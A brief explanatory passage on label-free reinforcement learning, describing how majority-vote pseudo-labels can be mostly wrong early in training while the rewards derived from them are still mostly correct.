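When there is no answer key, the accuracy of the answers used in its place can differ widely from the accuracy of the rewards. In one study that used the policy's majority answer as the key, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer was wrong, the policy's other wrong answers rarely matched it, so most of them still received no reward.
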